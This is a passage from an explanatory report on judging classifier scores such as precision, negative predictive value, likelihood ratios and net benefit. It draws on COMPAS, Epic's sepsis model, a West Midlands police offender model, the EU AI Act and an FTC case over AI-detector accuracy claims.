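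According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in building its data set, which put the share of defendants who reoffended within two years at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers precision, the share of higher-risk labels that were right. If those two rates stay the same, precision falls from about 60% to about 51%. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding almost intact but makes the tool look less reliable on the measure its developer preferred.

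A reviewer who saw only COMPAS's precision would have approved it as even-handed, while one who saw only its false positive rates would have rejected it as discriminatory. To choose between these measures, a reviewer needs to know how the risk labels will be used. If judges use them to keep people in jail before trial, the errors harm people wrongly labelled higher risk, and the rate of this error is higher among Black defendants. If officials use them to offer drug treatment or job training, the errors harm people who needed help but were labelled lower risk, and the rate of this error is higher among white defendants.

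To make the false positive rates equal with the same tool, a court would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants or a lower one for white defendants. Two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race. The two sides could not settle whether that is fairer by checking each other's calculations.

### A hospital's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients need treatment quickly. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals have used it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

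In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers also counted the results at a score of 6, a threshold the hospital might use.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
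| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It raised an alarm for 18% of all stays with a precision of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alarms would not have helped either, because doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged.

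A hospital manager who saw only Epic's AUC would probably have bought the model, since many papers call a value of 0.8 good. A manager who saw only the negative predictive value might have bought it even after the Michigan test. In that test, 95% of patients without an alarm did not have sepsis, but neither did 93% of all patients, so the absence of an alarm was only slightly reassuring. Patients whose sepsis was missed bore the worst of the model's errors, especially if staff assumed that patients without an alarm were safe. Other patients would have waited while nurses answered more than 6,000 false alarms.

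Epic told reporters at the time that the researchers had not allowed for the adjustments a hospital makes before using the model. Part of the difference also came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Hospitals assign billing codes for payment, so a model can predict them well without warning a doctor in time.

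The timing of the predictions affects the score too. In 2024, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the model on about 77,000 patients. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they had ordered, which raises the AUC without warning anyone earlier.

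In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The sensitivity of 33% therefore describes the old version at one hospital, and the new version may perform differently at each hospital that trains it. A manager deciding whether to use it now would need the four counts from their own hospital, counting only alarms that came early enough for someone to act.

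## Which uses a set of scores can justify

A hospital manager who has the four counts for a sepsis alarm still has to decide what nurses may do when it sounds and what they may stop doing when it doesn't. The same scores can justify one decision but not the other. The table lists four common uses of a classifier and the scores relevant to each.

| Use | Scores that bear on it | What the scores leave open |
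|---|---|---|
| Acting on a flag | Precision at the base rate expected in use | What happens to people wrongly flagged |
| Clearing people without a flag | Negative predictive value, compared with that of a rule that clears everyone; sensitivity | Whether anyone checks these people now |
| Ranking cases for staff to look at | Precision and sensitivity among the cases staff have time for; AUC | Whether staff would have found the same cases anyway |
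| Planning resources | Error in the predicted totals | Whether the records count what the planner needs to know |

Ranking matters when a tool flags more people than staff can handle. In October 2022 the West Midlands offender dashboard covered 97,643 people in the two trial areas, where 39 constables managed offenders. At the rate it flagged people in use, the model would have produced more than 10,000 names, about 270 for each constable. Officers would have had to start at the top of the list, but the lab published scores for only one cut-off, 0.6. Those scores can't show whether people at the top were at higher risk than people just above the cut-off. To show that, the lab would have had to report, for example, how many of the top 200 people turned out to be high harm.

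Even a correct flag may be of no use. Officers told West Midlands Police that the dashboard listed people who had died or were in prison. A ranking could also have excellent precision, but officers would learn nothing new from it if they already knew the offenders at the top. Babuta recommended concentrating on "hidden risk", meaning people whom officers do not yet supervise.

Planning can tolerate more error, because errors about individuals can cancel out or a manager can correct for them. In use, the offender model flagged 107 people in every 1,000, while 54 in every 1,000 were high harm. A manager who counted flags would plan for about twice as many people as necessary, but one who knew the error rates could halve the count. But a good estimate of a total does not justify acting against any one person. West Midlands Police's *Exploratory Analysis of Sexual Convictions* examines what affects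 the outcome of rape investigations, such as the number of officers assigned. The force used the analysis to think about staffing, and says that it did not design it to predict outcomes or triage investigations.

### Likelihood ratios

Precision combines what a tool contributes with how common the target already was. Likelihood ratios separate the two. The positive ratio is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds, and the negative ratio does the same for the absence of a flag:

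positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In use, the offender model had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.93, so its positive likelihood ratio was 0.75 / 0.07 = 10.7 and its negative likelihood ratio was 0.25 / 0.93 = 0.27. About 5.4% of people were high harm, so the odds of a person being high harm were 54 to 946, or 0.057.

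| | Odds before | Ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.057 | 10.7 | 0.61 | 0.61 / 1.61 = 38% |
| Not flagged | 0.057 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.015 / 1.015 = 1.5% |

A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. A common rule of thumb in medicine treats a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence. By that rule, a flag from the model was strong evidence of high harm, and the absence of a flag was only weak evidence against it. But because the base rate of high harm was low, 62% of the flags were wrong, and 98.5% of the people without a flag were not high harm.

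### Ruling in and ruling out

Medical students learn that a positive result on a highly specific test rules a disease in, and a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules it out. The formulas show why this often works. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% cuts false alarms to a fifth and so multiplies the positive likelihood ratio by five. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% increases the positive likelihood ratio by only an eighth but halves the negative likelihood ratio.

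The rule fails when the other score is very poor. The carpal tunnel test that Trevethan described had 98% specificity but 5% sensitivity. Its positive ratio was therefore only 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, and nine in ten positive results were wrong. The same can happen with very high sensitivity. In the prostate study, lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 raised sensitivity to nearly 100%, but at either cut-off about 4% of the men with a negative result had significant cancer.

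The rule also leaves out the base rate. If one person in 1,000 is ill, only 1.8% of the people the hospital's tool flags are ill, so a doctor could not rule the disease in from a flag. If 80% of patients were ill, 30% of those the tool did not flag would be ill too, and a doctor could not rule the disease out from the lack of a flag.

### Clearing people the model does not flag

Oswald and colleagues tentatively suggested that if the offender model's precision stayed low while its specificity was high, the police should use it only to identify people who were unlikely to move into high harm crime. The suggestion seems reasonable because most of the model's flags were wrong, but specificity is the wrong score to support it.

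Specificity is measured only on people known not to be high harm, but an officer deciding whether to clear someone knows only that the model didn't flag them. If the model had flagged 7% of people at random, its specificity would still have been 93%, even though unflagged people would have had the same 5.4% risk as everyone else.

The relevant score here is negative predictive value, which was 98.5% in use. Only 1.5% of unflagged people were high harm, compared with 5.4% of everyone, so the suggestion is better supported than the reasoning behind it. But clearing everyone without using any model would have been right 94.6% of the time. If 30% of a group were high harm and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 10% of the people it did not flag would be high harm.

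Advertisers can benefit from the same effect. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer detection app that claims 99.8% accuracy. A system that never detected melanoma could roughly match that figure. The news headline cited in the paper refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", so the figure is probably a negative predictive value, which would be high for almost any test for a rare disease.

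The suggestion does worse on the task that mattered most to the lab, finding people who newly become high harm. Projecting the lab's two months of results over two years gives a base rate of about 1.2%. With a sensitivity of 0.56 and a specificity of 0.89, the negative likelihood ratio is 0.49, so not being flagged only halves a person's risk, to 0.6%. Negative predictive value would be 99.4%, compared with 98.8% for clearing everyone. The model would also clear 44% of the people who went on to become high harm.

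It is also unclear what clearing people would achieve. The force supervised only about one in eight of the offenders in its data in 2019, and clearing someone whom no officer supervises changes nothing. Clearing people would matter if the force withdrew supervision or help from those without a flag. In the in-use figures, 13 of every 54 high-harm people, about a quarter, have no flag. Before approving such a withdrawal, a committee would need the negative predictive value among supervised people and a decision about how many misses the force would accept.

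### When 38% is enough

Whether a precision of 38% is good enough depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people assessed and t is the lowest risk at which the action would be worth taking. Suppose the action is an offer of job training or addiction treatment, and the police consider failing to reach one person who needs it as bad as making nine unnecessary offers. Then t is 10%, and each false alarm counts for a ninth of a true positive. For 1,000 people and the in-use figures:

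net benefit = 41 / 1,000 − (66 / 1,000) × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.041 − 0.007 = 0.034

For every 1,000 people, this is as good as offering help to 34 who need it and to nobody who doesn't. The net benefit is zero for making no offers and −0.051 for making one to everybody, so following the flags is the best of the three.

For a coercive measure, many people would consider one wrongly targeted person at least as bad as one miss. That makes t at least 50%. At 50%, net benefit is 0.041 − 0.066 = −0.025, which is worse than not using the model.

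Net benefit falls to zero when t equals the precision, 38%. If t is below 1.5%, the risk among people without a flag, acting on everyone would be better. These scores therefore support only actions that become worthwhile at a risk between 1.5% and 38%. An offer of help could fall within that range. But precision for forecasting who newly becomes high harm was probably only 6% to 10%, so the police would have to accept nine to 16 unnecessary offers for each person they reached in time.

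A committee also has to check that the help on offer is really voluntary. The July 2019 minutes of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner describe offender management as helping people "turn their lives around". In October 2022, offender managers agreed to pass flagged names to neighbourhood officers for "normal neighbourhood policing activity", which could feel very different to the person being visited. If the committee approves voluntary help, it should specify whether people can refuse it and what happens if they do.

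Some uses would be unjustified even if precision were much higher. Oswald (2022), in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, warns against overlooking the law on particular police activities, such as stop and search, when assessing algorithmic tools. In England and Wales, an officer normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will find items such as weapons or stolen goods. A forecast of what someone may do over two years does not indicate what that person is carrying today.

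### What an approval can require

A committee doesn't have to choose between approving a tool and rejecting it. It can attach conditions that tie the approval to the evidence.

For the offender model, a committee could have allowed inspectors to offer voluntary support to people with a probability of 0.6 or more, and ruled out using the flags for searches, arrests or bail. The lab would then have needed new approval to change the cut-off or the use. Officers also need to see the limits. Babuta recommended a warning next to each prediction that "accuracy and confidence may vary depending on context". Officers would have learned more from "Of every 100 people flagged, about 38 were high harm".

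**Counts with confidence intervals.** A test's score is an estimate, because a different sample of people would give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The table shows how the interval for a sensitivity of 90% narrows as the number of ill patients grows.

| Ill patients in the test | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
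|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Testing more healthy patients does not narrow this interval. A developer who tests 10,000 people, ten of them ill, still knows the sensitivity only to within the range in the top row. A cautious committee could require the lower end of the interval, rather than the estimate, to meet its minimum sensitivity.

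A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. In the West Midlands check, 345 people became high harm, which gives an interval of about 51% to 61% around the sensitivity of 56%. The two-month follow-up was a much bigger problem that no confidence interval would have shown. Intervals can also be too narrow if the cases are not independent, for example when a test set contains several photographs of the same patient.

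**Results on the local population.** The people in the test need to resemble the people staff will use the tool on. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers often match the test set to the population on one characteristic at a time, such as sex or ethnicity. The set can then have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but too few Black women to show whether the tool works for them. Roughly 1,850 offenders can be enough for a local test. At a base rate of 5.4%, they would include about 100 high harm people, and the interval around a sensitivity of 75% would extend about nine percentage points either way.

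The scores a tool needs depend partly on whether it would replace current practice or supplement it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. A tool that replaced those checks should do better than the dermatologists, while one that only supplemented visits to a general practitioner might be useful with lower scores. They also ask whether developers should compare a tool with the average professional or the best one. The West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee's *‘A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation’: Response to Consultation* (2023) lists comparison with existing methods and the consequences of acting on wrong outputs among the issues that reviewers must investigate.

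Nobody seems to have measured how well West Midlands officers chose people without the model. The force could have had officers and the model each pick the same number of people, then counted how many in each group became high harm. But if officers had also offered those people help, anyone the help kept from becoming high harm would have counted as a false alarm. A controlled study could avoid this by randomly choosing which flagged people to offer help. It would also show whether the help works, which calculations of net benefit assume.

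Such comparisons need records kept from the start. In 2023 West Midlands Police could not say how many of the model's scores offender managers had reviewed during the trial. The lab had suggested recording scores and decisions in each offender's management plan, as a starting point for an evaluation.

**A trigger for renewed review.** Checking a two-year forecast against outcomes takes two years, but the share of people flagged is known at once. For the offender model, that share rose from 7% in the original test to about 11% in October 2021. If the committee had required the lab to report back when the share exceeded 9%, for instance, the model would have returned for review in its first month. Other sensible triggers are a rebuilt model, a new use, or a change in the system that supplies the data.

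Oswald wrote in 2022 that the West Midlands committee had not yet been able to monitor a tool in live use and could not start investigations itself. In its 2023 response, the committee said a national review body should follow each project throughout its development and keep an inventory of how the projects turned out in use.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make developers of high-risk AI systems declare some of the systems' scores. These systems include many tools for law enforcement, education and public services, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to state the level and the metrics. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also give the tool's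 intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A lower base rate in use than in testing seems to be one such circumstance, but the article doesn't mention base rates. The instructions must also report performance for particular groups "when appropriate".

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the European standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management, and the one on accuracy was still a draft. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a non-binding guideline on accuracy and expects the draft standard to become the basis for assessing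 systems once the EU adopts it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the Commission defines "accuracy" in the Act as a system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it, rather than as the share of correct classifications. They find that neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe which metrics to use in a given context, how to justify the choice, or what level is good enough. They expect the coming standards to set out procedures but leave the difficult judgements to developers, who in most cases will also assess their own compliance. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's broad scope.

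A developer with the scores from the offender model's first test could therefore declare its accuracy of 97% and specificity of 99.7% and leave out precision, but would have to justify that choice in the technical documentation. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, also encourages developers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform metrics and thresholds cannot work across such varied uses. Their argument is strong against a single pass mark but weaker against uniform disclosure. A law could require disclosure of the four counts and the expected base rate for every classifier without setting minimum scores.

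### Police guidance and records in Britain

The AI Act does not bind British police forces. Oswald quotes a description of police technology in England and Wales as having "no single regulatory voice" and calls for agreed scientific standards for deciding whether a tool works. Forces do have guidance, including ALGO-CARE and the College of Policing's Evaluation Toolkit, but neither sets a minimum precision. West Midlands Police used ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms that includes accuracy, when it first took the rape analysis to its ethics committee. Babuta referred the force to the Evaluation Toolkit for describing what a project should achieve.

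The government's website also has transparency records, in which public bodies describe their algorithms in a standard format. The record for the rape analysis covers its purpose, data, risks and the alternatives considered, but it has no performance scores and no heading for them. The analysis made no predictions about individual cases, so sensitivity and precision would not have applied. But the record does include a claim that the force could improve successful outcomes by about 30% without more officers, with no confidence interval for that figure.

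### Advertised accuracy in the United States

US law instead penalises false claims after companies have made them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing and correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI. It also alleged in its complaint that Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model itself. If so, a buyer who asked the company about the test might not have got a useful answer.

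The 53% is a sensitivity because it covers only AI-written text, although the FTC called it an accuracy figure. It cannot alone show that the product "did no better than a coin toss", as an FTC official said, because that also depends on how much human writing the tool flagged. If the tool also flagged 53% of human writing, its flags would be worthless. If it flagged only 2%, a flag would multiply the odds that a text was AI-written by about 26, although the tool would still miss nearly half of AI-written text.

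The FTC has since made its order final. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. It must keep that evidence and send the agency compliance reports. The order binds only Workado, and the FTC's published analysis does not specify a score, test population or minimum sample. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the standard of evidence for such claims is still developing but will probably require information about how developers trained and tested the model.

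A newer FTC proposal on "accuracy" concerns what AI systems may output, and it would not help a buyer compare two classifiers. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency warned companies against altering AI models' outputs to comply with state laws, because this might deceive consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

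A well-supported accuracy claim can still mislead a buyer, because a detector that is 98% accurate can raise many false alarms when few of the texts it checks are AI-written. The FTC's analysis of the Workado order does not state whether a company would have to mention this limitation.
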